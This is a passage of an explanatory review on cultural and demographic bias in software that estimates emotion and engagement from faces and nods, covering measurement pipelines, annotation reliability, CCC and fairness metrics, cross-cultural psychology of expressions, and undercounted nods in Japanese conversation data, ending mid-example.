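# Cultural and demographic bias in the automatic recognition of emotion and engagement from faces and gestures

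## What do these systems measure, and what counts as bias in them?

The automatic recognition of emotion and engagement is a branch of computer vision in which software estimates from video what a person feels and how involved they are in a conversation or task. Systems record *affect*, the person's emotional state, either as a category (happy, angry, afraid) or as a position on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. They usually record *engagement*, the person's level of involvement, as a number from 0 to 1. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) lists uses including the detection of depression and post-traumatic stress, robots that adapt a lesson to a pupil's face, and systems in cars.

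Software that recognizes emotion or engagement is often more accurate for some people than for others. A model trained on recordings of one population can make errors on another, and researchers have measured differences in accuracy across races, genders, ages and language groups. The meaning of these differences depends on how the software calculates its score and what researchers compare that score with.

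### From a video frame to a score

Suppose a camera films a woman at 25 frames a second as she listens to a friend over a video link. To process one of those frames, OpenFace 3.0, a free toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University, first uses a small neural network to search the image for a face and return a box around it with a confidence score. The software then aligns the face to a standard position.

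Another network locates the *landmarks*, fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. For each landmark it produces a heatmap, which can be read as a probability distribution over the point's possible positions. The software takes a weighted average of the heatmap as the point's coordinates. Hu and colleagues trained this network on two collections of photographs, one with 68 landmarks per face and one with 98.

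These systems can measure *head pose*, which is the angle of the head in three directions: pitch (up and down), yaw (left and right) and roll (tilt). They can also measure *action units*, which are numbered facial movements. For example, AU12 raises the lip corners, as in a smile, and AU4 lowers the eyebrows. Because facial movements tend to occur together, OpenFace 3.0 computes a separate description of each action unit, links the descriptions that are similar for a given face, and adjusts each one using those linked to it before it outputs a result. A separate layer of the same model assigns the face one of eight emotions, a task known as *facial expression recognition*.

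All these outputs are computed from one shared set of numbers, which combines the landmarks with a general description of the face. The network that produces this description was first trained for face recognition, that is, telling people apart, and then adapted to expressions through further training. Because of that initial training, the numbers may carry information about who the person is as well as what the face is doing.

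Many newer models don't use the named movements. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of MultiMediate, a yearly research competition that gave entrants both kinds of input. The OpenFace 2.0 toolkit produces 714 numbers per frame, and OpenFace 3.0 produces 21. VideoMAE v2, a general-purpose video network, produces 1,408 numbers for a clip of 16 frames. A researcher can find the smile in the toolkits' lists but not among the 1,408 numbers, so if a model that uses VideoMAE v2 fails on some group of people, the reason is harder to trace.

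A single frame cannot distinguish a nod from a bowed head, so most systems add a model that works over time. Funk, Okada and André (2024) describe a simple one in *Multilingual Dyadic Interaction Corpus NoXi+J*. They fed 49 streams of numbers into an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from frame to frame. The streams included 17 action units, 20 properties of the body such as open or crossed arms, the three head angles, and a count of nods, defined as quick switches of more than 2.5 degrees between upward and downward movement. Another stream marked vocal *backchannels*, which are signals a listener gives without taking over the turn to speak, such as the English "uh huh" or the Japanese *sou desu ne*. Nods can also be backchannels. From 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds, the model predicted the person's engagement in the next frame as a single number.

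### What the output is compared with

No instrument measures engagement directly. Funk and colleagues cite one definition of engagement as the process by which people start, maintain and end their perceived connection to each other, and another as the value a participant attaches to being with the other person and continuing the interaction. Both refer to something in the participants' minds, but a camera records only their behaviour.

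So researchers rely on *annotators*, people who watch the recordings and supply the labels used to train and test a model. The best-known labels of this kind are those for NoXi, a set of screen-to-screen conversations in which an "expert" talks about a favourite subject to a "novice". In *MultiMediate '23*, Müller, Balazia and colleagues (2023) had two to seven annotators per session, 3.6 on average, score every video frame from 0 to 1. They called the mean of these scores the gold standard.

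The human ratings used as the standard for these systems are not very firm. Funk and colleagues added Japanese and Chinese conversations (NoXi-J) to NoXi, and more than 40 annotators from four countries worked on the combined collection, NoXi+J. Their agreement was 0.63 on an index where 1 is perfect, and two annotators typically differed by 0.14 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers note that nobody can establish a definitive truth, even by asking the participants.

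Engagement is what Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call an unobservable construct. Like socioeconomic status or teacher effectiveness, it has to be inferred from what can be observed, and the inference rests on assumptions. They write a measurement as the true value plus an error, so the average of many measurements approaches the truth only if the errors average out to zero. Their example is height on dating websites. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging the reported heights does not recover the real difference between the sexes. Similarly, averaging several annotators' ratings reduces their individual quirks but not a habit they share, such as reading a still face as boredom.

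Emotion labels are, if anything, further removed from a person's inner state. Many classifiers learn from photographs that researchers gathered through internet searches, and each label is the emotion someone attributed to a stranger's face.

"Engagement" also refers to different quantities in different datasets. For the 2026 competition, Funk, Withanage Don and their co-organisers added recordings of children at play, with separate labels for task engagement (from goal-oriented play to no play) and social engagement (from solitary to cooperative). They tested models only on frames where all annotators had chosen the same label. A good score on these recordings therefore does not mean the same thing as a good score on NoXi.

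### Culture, language, nationality and race

To test whether a system works worse for some people, researchers have to sort people into groups, but the available labels rarely match the groups they need to compare. *Culture* here means the habits and expectations that people learn from those they live among, including when to smile, nod or look away. Recordings are seldom labelled for culture; some give a language or a country instead, and others provide only a face.

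Language is the most common stand-in for culture, at least in the neighbouring field of language technology. Of the papers covered by the survey *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% used language and 22.2% used a country or region. But people who share a language may not share a culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Countries are little better as stand-ins, because national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country and leave out diasporas, as *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) argues.

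NoXi+J has the same problem. Its English-language group contains people from more than ten cultural backgrounds, its German group three and its French group four. Its Chinese conversations took place in Japan, where the researchers had found many native Chinese speakers near their laboratory. Novices in the English sessions nodded 7.9 times a minute, close to the Japanese rate of 8.0 and well above the German rate of 6.5. Funk and colleagues attribute the high English rate to participants with an Asian cultural background. Someone who took "English" to mean "British culture" would therefore draw a false conclusion about how British people listen. Such a set of speakers is more accurately called a *language group*.

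Studies of photographs usually group people by race, and they use the word even more narrowly. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) use race and gender to mean only visible traits as an observer perceives them. Their large photograph collection had no demographic information, so they guessed it with FairFace, a program that sorts faces into seven racial groups and two genders. Its accuracy is above 75.4% for race and 92.0% for gender. They consider the guesses an acceptable proxy for what people would report about themselves when the aim is to find trends across groups. Gender is similarly limited in the engagement recordings, where participants could describe themselves only as male or female. Age is easier to define, but its effects can easily be confused with those of the other traits when one group of volunteers consists mostly of students.

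These distinctions matter because different causes of error affect different groups. For example, FairFace might label two women East Asian although one grew up in Osaka and the other in Toronto. A face tracker that handles their features badly will make errors on both, but a model that misreads Japanese listening habits will make errors only on the woman from Osaka. A study that groups people by perceived race averages these cases together, so it may find a small gap when half the group has a large one. A study that groups people by language can instead attribute to culture an error caused by the camera or lighting in one laboratory.

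### Measuring accuracy

For categories, the simplest measure of accuracy is the share of correct answers. Engagement, valence and arousal are continuous, and two formulas dominate there. Write $y_i$ for the label of frame $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction and $N$ for the number of frames. The *mean squared error* is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

and lower is better. The *concordance correlation coefficient* is

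$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_{\hat{y}}}{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_{\hat{y}}^2 + (\mu_y - \mu_{\hat{y}})^2}$$

where $\mu$ stands for an average, $\sigma$ for a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) and $\rho$ for the ordinary correlation between labels and predictions. It runs from -1 to 1. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping*, explain it as the ordinary correlation times a penalty. The correlation registers whether predictions rise and fall with the labels. The penalty shrinks the result if the predictions have the wrong spread or the wrong average level.

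A constant error in the predictions can greatly lower the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). Suppose the labels for a group average 0.7 and the predictions average 0.5, both have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two correlate perfectly. The numerator is 2 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.2² = 0.06, so CCC is about 0.33. Adding 0.2 to every prediction would raise it to 1. This error of 0.2 is not far above the 0.14 to 0.15 by which the NoXi+J annotators differ among themselves.

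The MSE in this example is 0.04. A model that outputs 0.7 for every frame would have a lower MSE, 0.01, but a CCC of zero, because a constant cannot correlate with anything. Pandit and Schuller prove that a lower MSE does not guarantee a higher CCC. In *MultiMediate ’25*, Withanage Don, Funk and colleagues (2025) trained their reference models to minimise MSE and then ranked them by CCC, while the 2024 study of NoXi+J reported only MSE, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

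CCC also depends on how widely scores vary, which complicates comparisons between groups. If the correlation stays perfect and the error stays at 0.2, but the spread of both labels and predictions doubles to 0.2, CCC rises to 0.08/0.12, or 0.67, though the model is wrong by exactly as much on every frame. A group whose annotators used a wide range of scores will therefore tend to get a better CCC than one whose labels bunch together. The *transfer gap*, the difference between a model's accuracy on the group it learned from and on another group, can grow or shrink even when the model's errors stay the same.

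### Measuring fairness

The most direct test of fairness is *equal accuracy*, meaning that each group has the same share of correct answers, the same mean squared error (MSE) or the same concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). It is easy to explain but ignores the direction of the errors. For example, a model that scores one group too high and another too low by the same amount has the same MSE for both.

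*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed *equalized odds*, which requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group. To meet it, a program that detects anger must recognise the same share of the faces labelled "angry" in each group, and mistake the same share of the remaining faces for angry. The relaxed version, *equal opportunity*, keeps only the first requirement. To get a single number for programs with several emotions and several racial groups, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues find the gap in recognition rate between the best-served and worst-served group for each emotion, then average the gaps.

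*Demographic parity* ignores the true outcome and compares only the predictions:

$$P(\hat{y} = + \mid \text{group 1}) = P(\hat{y} = + \mid \text{group 2})$$

where + is the favourable result. If a university admits 35% of its white applicants, it must also admit 35% of its black applicants. Hardt and colleagues object that this rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the true rates differ. Engagement data supply a live case, because the Japanese sessions in NoXi+J have noticeably higher labels on average than the European ones. A model that predicted equal average engagement for both would have to contradict the labels.

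Whether that counts against parity depends on why the labels differ. If the Japanese participants really were more engaged, the objection holds. If the annotators just scored them more generously, a model that copied this generosity would satisfy equalized odds, and parity would be the more sensible demand. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) draws on a legal distinction that fits this choice, between "bias-preserving" measures, which match error rates and so take existing labels as given, and "bias-transforming" measures, which match decision rates. No general rule determines which to use, and the definitions can conflict mathematically, so a developer cannot always satisfy both.

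The measure that matters most for engagement is *conditional demographic disparity*, or CDD, and here one name covers two quantities. CDD began in law. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposed it as a statistic to help European judges assess possible discrimination in cases where nobody has true outcomes to check decisions against. It compares a protected group's share of the favourable decisions with its share of the unfavourable ones, among people who are alike in some factor that might justify a difference, such as education. Withanage Don and colleagues use the name for something else. For gender they compute

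$$\text{CDD}_G = E[\hat{y} \mid \text{male}, y] - E[\hat{y} \mid \text{female}, y]$$

which is the average prediction for men minus that for women at the same labelled engagement $y$. For language they subtract the average prediction for everyone from the average for one language group, again at the same label. In practice they sort frames into about ten bins by label, take the difference within each bin and average across the bins, with more weight for fuller bins. Zero means no disparity.

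Because it conditions on the label, this version is closer to equalized odds than to the legal measure, so a value near zero doesn't show that a system would satisfy a court. It also misses some errors that equalized odds would catch, because positive and negative differences cancel. If a model scores women 0.1 too high when they are bored and 0.1 too low when they are absorbed, and scores men exactly, its gender CDD can be zero. The language version includes the language group itself in the comparison group, so the result depends on the group's share of the frames. Suppose a model scores Chinese speakers 0.2 too low at every level of engagement and everyone else correctly. Their CDD is -0.18 if they supply a tenth of the frames in each bin, but only -0.1 if they supply half.

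### Where bias can enter

The system might give the woman listening to her friend an engagement score well below the one she would give herself. The cause may be a tracking error. If the software misses her face in some frames or puts the landmarks in the wrong place, the action units and head angles calculated from them are wrong too, and so is everything the model computes from those.

A system may also track behaviour perfectly but misjudge the state behind it. A model trained on listeners who move more when they are interested will give a low engagement score to someone who keeps still when paying attention, and more precise cameras would not correct this.

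The fault may instead lie in the labels. If annotators rated listeners like her too low, the model has learned to do the same. Equal accuracy, equalized odds and the MultiMediate form of CDD all use those labels as the reference, so they can all fail to detect the bias.

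## Do people in different cultures show emotion and attention differently?

Software can track a person correctly and still misjudge them. How often this happens depends partly on how much cultures differ in showing feelings, which psychologists have debated for decades.

### Universal expressions and display rules

According to the *universality thesis*, a few emotions each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere produce and recognise. Its best-known advocate, the American psychologist Paul Ekman, named six such emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Most facial expression recognition software still sorts faces into these six categories, plus one or two others.

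Ekman and Wallace Friesen tested the thesis among the Fore, a people of the New Guinea highlands who had met few outsiders, and published the results in 1971. An interpreter told each participant a short story, such as one about a man looking at something that smells bad, and asked them to point to the matching face among two or three photographs. Most participants chose the face an American would have chosen, although they often confused fear with surprise.

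The thesis allows for people's faces to move differently in the same situation. Ekman and Friesen used the term *display rules* for social norms about which feelings a person may show, to whom and how strongly. People following these rules may exaggerate, tone down or suppress an expression, or cover it with a different one. In their best-known experiment on display rules, Japanese and American students watched unpleasant films, including scenes of surgery. When the students sat alone, a hidden camera recorded similar expressions in both groups. With an experimenter in the room, the Japanese students more often covered their disgust with a smile. Engagement software is used in settings closer to the second condition, such as lessons and video calls, where people know that someone is watching.

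Daniel McDuff, Jeffrey Girard and Rana el Kaliouby looked for display rules on a much larger scale in 2017. They recorded 740,984 people in 12 countries watching television advertisements, some at home and others in market research facilities, and used software to measure smiles and furrowed brows. People from more individualist countries, where personal goals tend to come before those of the group, furrowed their brows more overall. They also smiled more than people from collectivist countries in the facilities, but less at home. Software that missed smiles more often in some countries could produce a false difference between them, but it would not easily explain why the difference reversed between the two settings.

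The more recent *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, reports that many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the West but accompanied similar reported feelings. For *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Sato, Hyniewska and colleagues (2019) asked 65 Japanese people to act out emotional scenarios. Only the standard expressions of happiness and surprise appeared clearly, although the same people could produce all six when they copied photographs.

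### Do people read their own group better?

Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, pooled the existing experiments and found that people recognised emotions better than chance across cultures, but did better still when the face belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group. If expressions were universal, there should be no such *in-group advantage* (also called the *own-group advantage*). The advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, which they measured by physical proximity, telephone traffic and whether the groups lived in the same country. Members of minority groups were also better at judging majority faces than majority members were at judging minority faces.

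The analysis covered 87 articles and over 22,000 participants, according to *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a note on the website for psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*. When shown photographs of the six posed emotions, people chose the expected label just under 80% of the time for faces from their own culture and 68% of the time for faces from other cultures. The average advantage for faces from one's own culture across the whole analysis is usually given as about 9%.

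One explanation is that cultures have *emotion dialects*, slightly different ways of making the same expression. Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004), in *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, found support for this by showing people in the United States, India and Japan whole faces built from only the left or only the right half of a photograph. The own-group advantage was greater for faces made from left halves. Prejudice against foreigners should affect both versions equally, so at least part of the advantage seems to lie in the expressions.

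Contact between cultures also appears to affect how well people recognise emotions. In an American sample described in *Exploring Cultural Differences in the Recognition of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, European Americans recognised 85% of basic emotions, Asian Americans 81% and people born in Asia 76%. For shame, the rates were 53%, 50% and 26%.

The best recent test gave a much smaller effect. In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) had 762 Dutch and 738 Chinese judges each watch short silent videos of both Dutch and Chinese people and choose among eight emotions. In some clips the people posed an emotion, and in others they retold an event from their lives that had made them feel it. Dutch judges were better than Chinese judges on posed faces of both nationalities, and both groups found the posed Chinese faces easier than the Dutch ones.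 The results did not show each group doing best on its own culture's faces, whether the expressions were posed or spontaneous.

This design shows how easily a researcher can mistake another effect for an own-group advantage. A study with only Chinese judges would have found that they did better on Chinese faces, and one with only Dutch faces would have found that Dutch judges did better.

The results may still contain a small own-group advantage. On posed expressions, the Dutch judges led by 5.3 percentage points for Dutch faces but only 2 points for Chinese ones. Half the difference between these leads, about 1.7 points, is the own-group advantage after adjusting for the judges' general skill and the faces' general clarity. For spontaneous expressions, the same calculation gives roughly half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. If anything, the selection of clips favoured an advantage,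 because the researchers kept only clips that people from the same culture could recognise above chance.

Cong and colleagues suggest that the test format may partly explain the Dutch lead. East Asian viewers more often see several emotions in one face, so they lose points on a test that accepts only one answer. The software's labels often come from the same kind of test.

Other results are mixed. Canadian and Chinese participants in a 2024 experiment showed an own-group advantage for anger and disgust, the only two emotions tested. But the 27 Japanese adults in *The Recognition of Cross-Cultural Emotional Faces Is Affected by Intensity and Ethnicity* judged ambiguous expressions more accurately on Caucasian faces than on Japanese ones. In *Visual processing and emotion perception from ingroup and outgroup facial expressions*, Cong, Sauter and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 99 Dutch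 people, who looked at Dutch and Chinese faces differently, but this had little to do with how accurately they judged the expressions.

### What happens without a list of emotion words

Most of these experiments give participants a list of emotion words. Westerners pick the expected word about 85% of the time, according to an article on Lisa Feldman Barrett's website, but Barrett argues that the evidence for universal expressions disappears when researchers remove the list. A participant who sees a scowl and the words "happy", "sad" and "angry" can reach the expected answer by elimination.

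In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson, Barrett and colleagues (2014) tested this among the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in remote north-western Namibia. 54 Himba participants and a comparison group at a Boston museum sorted 36 photographs into piles by emotion. The photographs showed six African American people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants first heard the six emotion words in their own language, and the others sorted freely.

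Without the words, the Americans made fairly clean piles of smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces, but mixed sadness with disgust. The Himba separated out the smiling and wide-eyed faces, and to some extent the neutral ones, and mixed the rest. When naming their piles, the average American used 4.45 emotion words such as "sadness", while the average Himba participant used 0.81 and more often described an action, such as laughing or looking at something. Americans scored 67.1% and the Himba 49.6% on a measure of how consistently people grouped faces of the same intended emotion.

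The emotion words helped the Americans separate sadness from disgust but changed the Himba piles only slightly. Across both cultures they raised consistency from 54.2% to 58.6%, just short of a statistically significant difference. So the missing words explain some of the gap between the cultures but evidently not all of it. The consistency measure has no known chance level, so it is hard to say how far the Himba were from guessing. Gendron and colleagues add that the Himba may have recognised smiling and wide-eyed faces because one group was pleasant and the other highly aroused, rather than because they saw happiness and fear. If that is right, valence and arousal would be recognised more consistently across cultures than named emotions.

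Leshin, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Language access differentially alters functional connectivity during emotion perception across cultures*, tested how emotion words affect brain activity when people look at faces. They scanned 15 people who had grown up in mainland China and had lived in the United States for about 18 months on average, and 21 White Americans. Participants viewed photographs of White women posing anger or disgust, after seeing either the matching English word or a row of Xs. In the Chinese participants, the word "disgust" made activity in a region that retrieves meanings less correlated with activity in regions that process faces and social information. The word "anger" had no such effect, and neither word had one in the White Americans.

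Leshin and colleagues speculate that the word spared Chinese participants some of the work of interpreting an unfamiliar expression. In a press notice, Scimex's *Our cultural upbringing changes how we read others' emotional facial expressions*, Leshin went further and said that AI tools must account for cultural variation. The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. The groups were small, the effect appeared for only one of two emotions, and the participants only watched the faces, so the experiment didn't show whether they interpreted them differently.

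### Expressions rebuilt from what people expect

In 2012, Rachael Jack and colleagues used computer animation instead of posed photographs to find out what expression a person has in mind for "anger" or "fear". *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* describes the method. On each trial, a program picked a few action units at random from a set of 42, gave each a random course over time and played the result as a 1.25-second animated face. The participant put the face into one of six emotion categories if any fitted. After thousands of trials, the researchers could calculate which facial movements made a given person answer "anger".

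*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes a study of 15 European and 15 Chinese participants. The Europeans' answers gave a distinct set of facial movements for each of six emotions. The Chinese participants' sets overlapped, and the muscles involved were less consistent. The Europeans relied more on the mouth and lower face, while the Chinese participants relied more on the eyes and upper face.

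This is perhaps the most direct warning for software in the psychological literature, because a model trained on Western faces learns to detect exactly these movements. But the experiment measured what people expect to see, which can differ from how faces in their culture move. Thirty participants is also a small sample for a claim about two large populations. Jack's team later studied more than 60 emotions and found four broad patterns of movement shared by both cultures, so their own results do not support the view that facial expressions depend entirely on culture.

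The same facial movement can also make a different impression on people from different cultures. Broad smiles suggest competence and intelligence to many Western viewers but may suggest naivety or incompetence in Eastern cultures, according to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review about "socially interactive agents" such as animated characters. In examples from *Effect of observer's cultural background and masking condition of target face*, Western and East Asian observers most typically disagreed over faces that the Westerners labelled "fear" and the East Asians "surprise", the same two emotions that the Fore confused.

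### Six million videos

The strongest recent evidence for shared expressions comes from everyday footage. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes a study, published in *Nature*, of six million public videos from 144 countries. One neural network labelled the facial expressions in each video, and another identified the context, such as a wedding, a sporting event or fireworks. The researchers then calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each context in 12 world regions, and compared the regions.

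Each of the 16 expressions was associated with particular contexts around the world. Expressions the network labelled "triumph" were associated with sport, and those it labelled "awe" with fireworks. About 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts were shared across regions, and neighbouring regions were generally more alike than distant ones. To check that the second network wasn't identifying contexts from faces, the researchers repeated the analysis on three million of the videos, using only titles and descriptions to identify the context. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker.

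The study is hard to dismiss because of its scale, and it covers behaviour that was not posed for a psychologist. An important weakness for software is that the people who labelled the training clips were all English speakers in India, who chose from a list of emotion words, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. The study therefore shows that faces these raters would call triumphant appear at sporting events in both Brazil and Korea, but not that Brazilians or Koreans would call them triumphant or that the people in the videos felt triumph. Cowen told the magazine that his team does not claim to infer feelings from facial movements.

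The choice of expressions may also have raised the 70% figure. The researchers started with 28 categories and kept the 16 on which their network performed best, so an expression that exists only in one region, or that Indian raters found hard to name, was unlikely to be included.

To address the problem of the raters, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from 4,659 photographs and rate each one, in their own language, for 48 emotions and mental states. They trained a neural network to predict these ratings and found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning, 21 of which showed strong evidence of universality. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, a company that develops software for reading emotion, so they had a commercial interest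 in the result. Still, it agrees with the video study's finding that most of the meaning is shared across cultures but a substantial minority is not.

### Does a face show what a person feels?

None of this shows how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about a thousand studies to find out whether angry people usually scowl, whether people scowl mainly when they are angry, and whether the answers hold across cultures. Studies typically find that angry people scowl about 30% of the time, which is above chance but means that they mostly do something else. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. The review concluded that nobody can confidently infer an emotion from a facial movement alone, in any culture.

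Defenders of universality replied that the review had tested a cruder theory than theirs. In the same journal issue, Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that the six traditional emotions capture only a small part of what people feel and express, and that researchers should study a wider range of emotions, and voice and posture as well as faces. In an earlier exchange, Keltner had objected that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. According to a second Scientific American article, Ekman's supporters accept that expressions vary considerably around the standard faces. The two sides therefore agree that expressions vary, but disagree about whether they share a common core worth calling universal.

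When a face is ambiguous, viewers in some cultures look at its surroundings for more information. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people judged the feelings of a figure in a group. During the first second, both Japanese and American participants looked at the central figure. By the next second, the Japanese participants were looking at the people in the background, while the Americans were still looking at the central figure. Most expression software crops the image to one face, which discards the information the Japanese participants looked for.

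### How listeners show that they are listening

Studies of conversation are smaller and mostly older than studies of emotion, but they are more relevant to engagement. In 1990 the linguist Senko Maynard compared casual conversations between Japanese students with those between American students. The Japanese listeners gave roughly twice as many backchannels (*aizuchi* in Japanese) over the same length of time.

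Patricia Clancy, Sandra Thompson, Ryoko Suzuki and Hongyin Tao compared English, Japanese and Mandarin in 1996. Listeners' brief responses made up nearly two in five changes of speaker in both English and Japanese, but about one in ten in Mandarin. Japanese listeners often responded in the middle of a clause, while Mandarin listeners tended to wait until the speaker had finished one.

English and Japanese look similar in this second comparison but very different in Maynard's, mainly because the two studies used different measures. Maynard counted responses over time and included head movements. Clancy and colleagues counted vocal responses as a share of speaker changes, and that share stays the same if responses and speaker changes both double. Any estimate of how much more the Japanese "backchannel" therefore has to be reported with the measure used.

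"Western" listeners also differ from one another. Bettina Heinz found in 2003 that Germans who spoke only German gave fewer backchannels than Americans, which is consistent with the lower nodding rate that software recorded for the German novices in NoXi+J. Some listeners also adapt to their partners. Sheida White reported in 1989 that Americans gave more backchannels when they talked to Japanese partners, while the Japanese kept to their usual style.

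Nods are easier to count than to interpret. Sotaro Kita and Sachiko Ide argued in 2007 that Japanese speakers exchange nods and *aizuchi* partly to build a social bond, regardless of what is being said. A Japanese listener who nods often may be interested or just polite, and a Chinese listener who stays silent until the end of a sentence may be following every word. Most of these studies involved a few dozen people, often students, so they show the direction of the differences more reliably than their size.

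### What each position predicts for a model

Suppose developers train a model on German recordings and apply it to Japanese ones. If expressions were universal and cultures had no display rules, the model should perform about equally well on both, and any gap would have to come from the tracking, the recording conditions or the labels.

If cultures differ in their display rules, the failure should be more specific. Japanese participants would move their faces for the same reasons as Germans, but more or less strongly depending on who was with them. The model's scores would rise and fall at the right moments but have the wrong average or spread. Their ordinary correlation with the labels would be largely unaffected, but their concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) would fall.

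Emotion dialects imply a moderate loss of accuracy across cultures, which shrinks with contact between the populations. The losses measured in people, from under 2 points in the Dutch and Chinese experiment to about 9 in the older literature, are probably a poor estimate of the loss for software. A Dutch judge has seen Chinese faces in films and on the street, whereas a model learns only from its training set.

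Barrett's position is the least encouraging for developers. If the link between a movement and a feeling depends on culture and situation, the model may rank the moments of a Japanese conversation in the wrong order, which would lower the correlation itself.

Cultural differences in listening habits can cause errors in predicted engagement that rescaling may or may not fix. Suppose a model has learned to predict engagement as 0.3 plus 0.05 for every nod per minute. A German listener who nods six times a minute gets 0.6, while an equally engaged Japanese listener who nods twice as often gets 0.9. If Japanese listeners nod twice as often at every level of engagement, their predictions are too high and too spread out but still in the right order, so a simple rescaling would fix them. If they nod mostly out of courtesy, the number of nods is a poor measure of their engagement, and rescaling would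 not help.

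## Where does face tracking fail, and for whom?

A listener's nod may last less than a second and move the head only a few degrees, so a camera system can easily miss it. Funk and colleagues counted nods in the NoXi+J conversations using head angles from a Microsoft Kinect, a depth-sensing camera placed above each participant's screen. Their software counted only nods of more than 2.5 degrees.

### Nods lost in the noise

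The researchers found that the software had missed many small nods, especially in the Japanese sessions, because it could not distinguish them from noise in the Kinect data. They did not report how many it missed, so the figures below cover only the nods it detected.

| Language group | Nods counted | Nods per minute, as published | Count divided by total recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,830 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
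| French | 2,380 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| English | 4,239 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Japanese | 5,851 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| Chinese | 2,167 | 7.5 | 7.9 |

The last two columns differ, perhaps because the published rates are averages over individual sessions. Japanese novices nodded 23% more often than German novices by the published rates, but 55% more often if the count is divided by the time.

In the Kinect data, the Japanese group's nodding rate is barely higher than the English group's, although the English rate is high partly because of participants with an Asian cultural background. Comparisons of Japanese and American conversation, such as Maynard's *Conversation management in contrast* (1990), suggest a larger difference. Oshima's *Achieving consensus through professionalized head nods* (2014) describes a six-second exchange in which a Japanese hairdresser and customer nodded six times each. Funk and colleagues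 acknowledge that their results do not completely match the literature.

The missed nods are one likely reason. Another is the setting, since a person standing in front of a screen and listening to an expert may nod differently from a student chatting with a friend. Without a count of the missed nods, nobody can say how much each reason contributes.

The researchers also tried other thresholds. The absolute numbers changed, but the distribution across the language groups stayed similar, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of choosing 2.5 degrees. The check is less useful for judging the missed nods, because a lower threshold cannot distinguish small nods from noise that looks the same. It counts both, and if the noise is similar in every group, it adds about the same number of false nods to each.

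### How large is a nod?

The 2.5-degree threshold looks high next to measurements of real nods. *Real-time Generation of Listener Nodding via Prediction of Kinematic Parameters* (2026), a study aimed at making on-screen characters nod naturally, reports a mean range of 0.0706 radians, or about 4 degrees, so many smaller nods presumably fall below the threshold. Other listeners nod more deeply. *Head movement and its relation to hearing*, a review, reports that nods during active listening range from 3 degrees of downward tilt to 15 degrees of upward tilt.

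In the 2026 study, 51.0% of nods had a single down-and-up cycle, 32.8% had two and 16.2% had three or more. *Structure of nods in conversation*, which analysed mainly Japanese speakers, found that each cycle tends to be smaller than the one before and that the last is markedly smaller. A detector with a fixed threshold may therefore catch the start of a long nod and miss its end. This doesn't matter if the software only detects whether a nod happened, but it makes the total too low if the software counts every cycle.

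Small nods also differ from large ones in meaning. According to earlier research cited in *Real-time Generation of Various Types of Nodding for Avatar Attentive Listening System* (2025), smaller nods tend to accompany "continuers", backchannels such as "uh huh" that invite the speaker to go on, while larger nods accompany assessments, such as "that's great". Oshima saw a similar pattern in a hair salon, where a customer nodded lightly while the stylist described the haircut, then gave one deep nod, after which the stylist moved the mirror to show the other side. A threshold removes mostly the light nods, so the software can detect almost no movement from an attentive listener who encourages the speaker with many small nods.

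### An invented example

Invented numbers show how far this can distort a comparison. Suppose that listeners in group A nod 10 times a minute, with an average size of 6 degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Listeners in group B nod more often, 12 times a minute, but their nods average 3.5 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the sizes follow a bell curve, the number of nods a detector reports is

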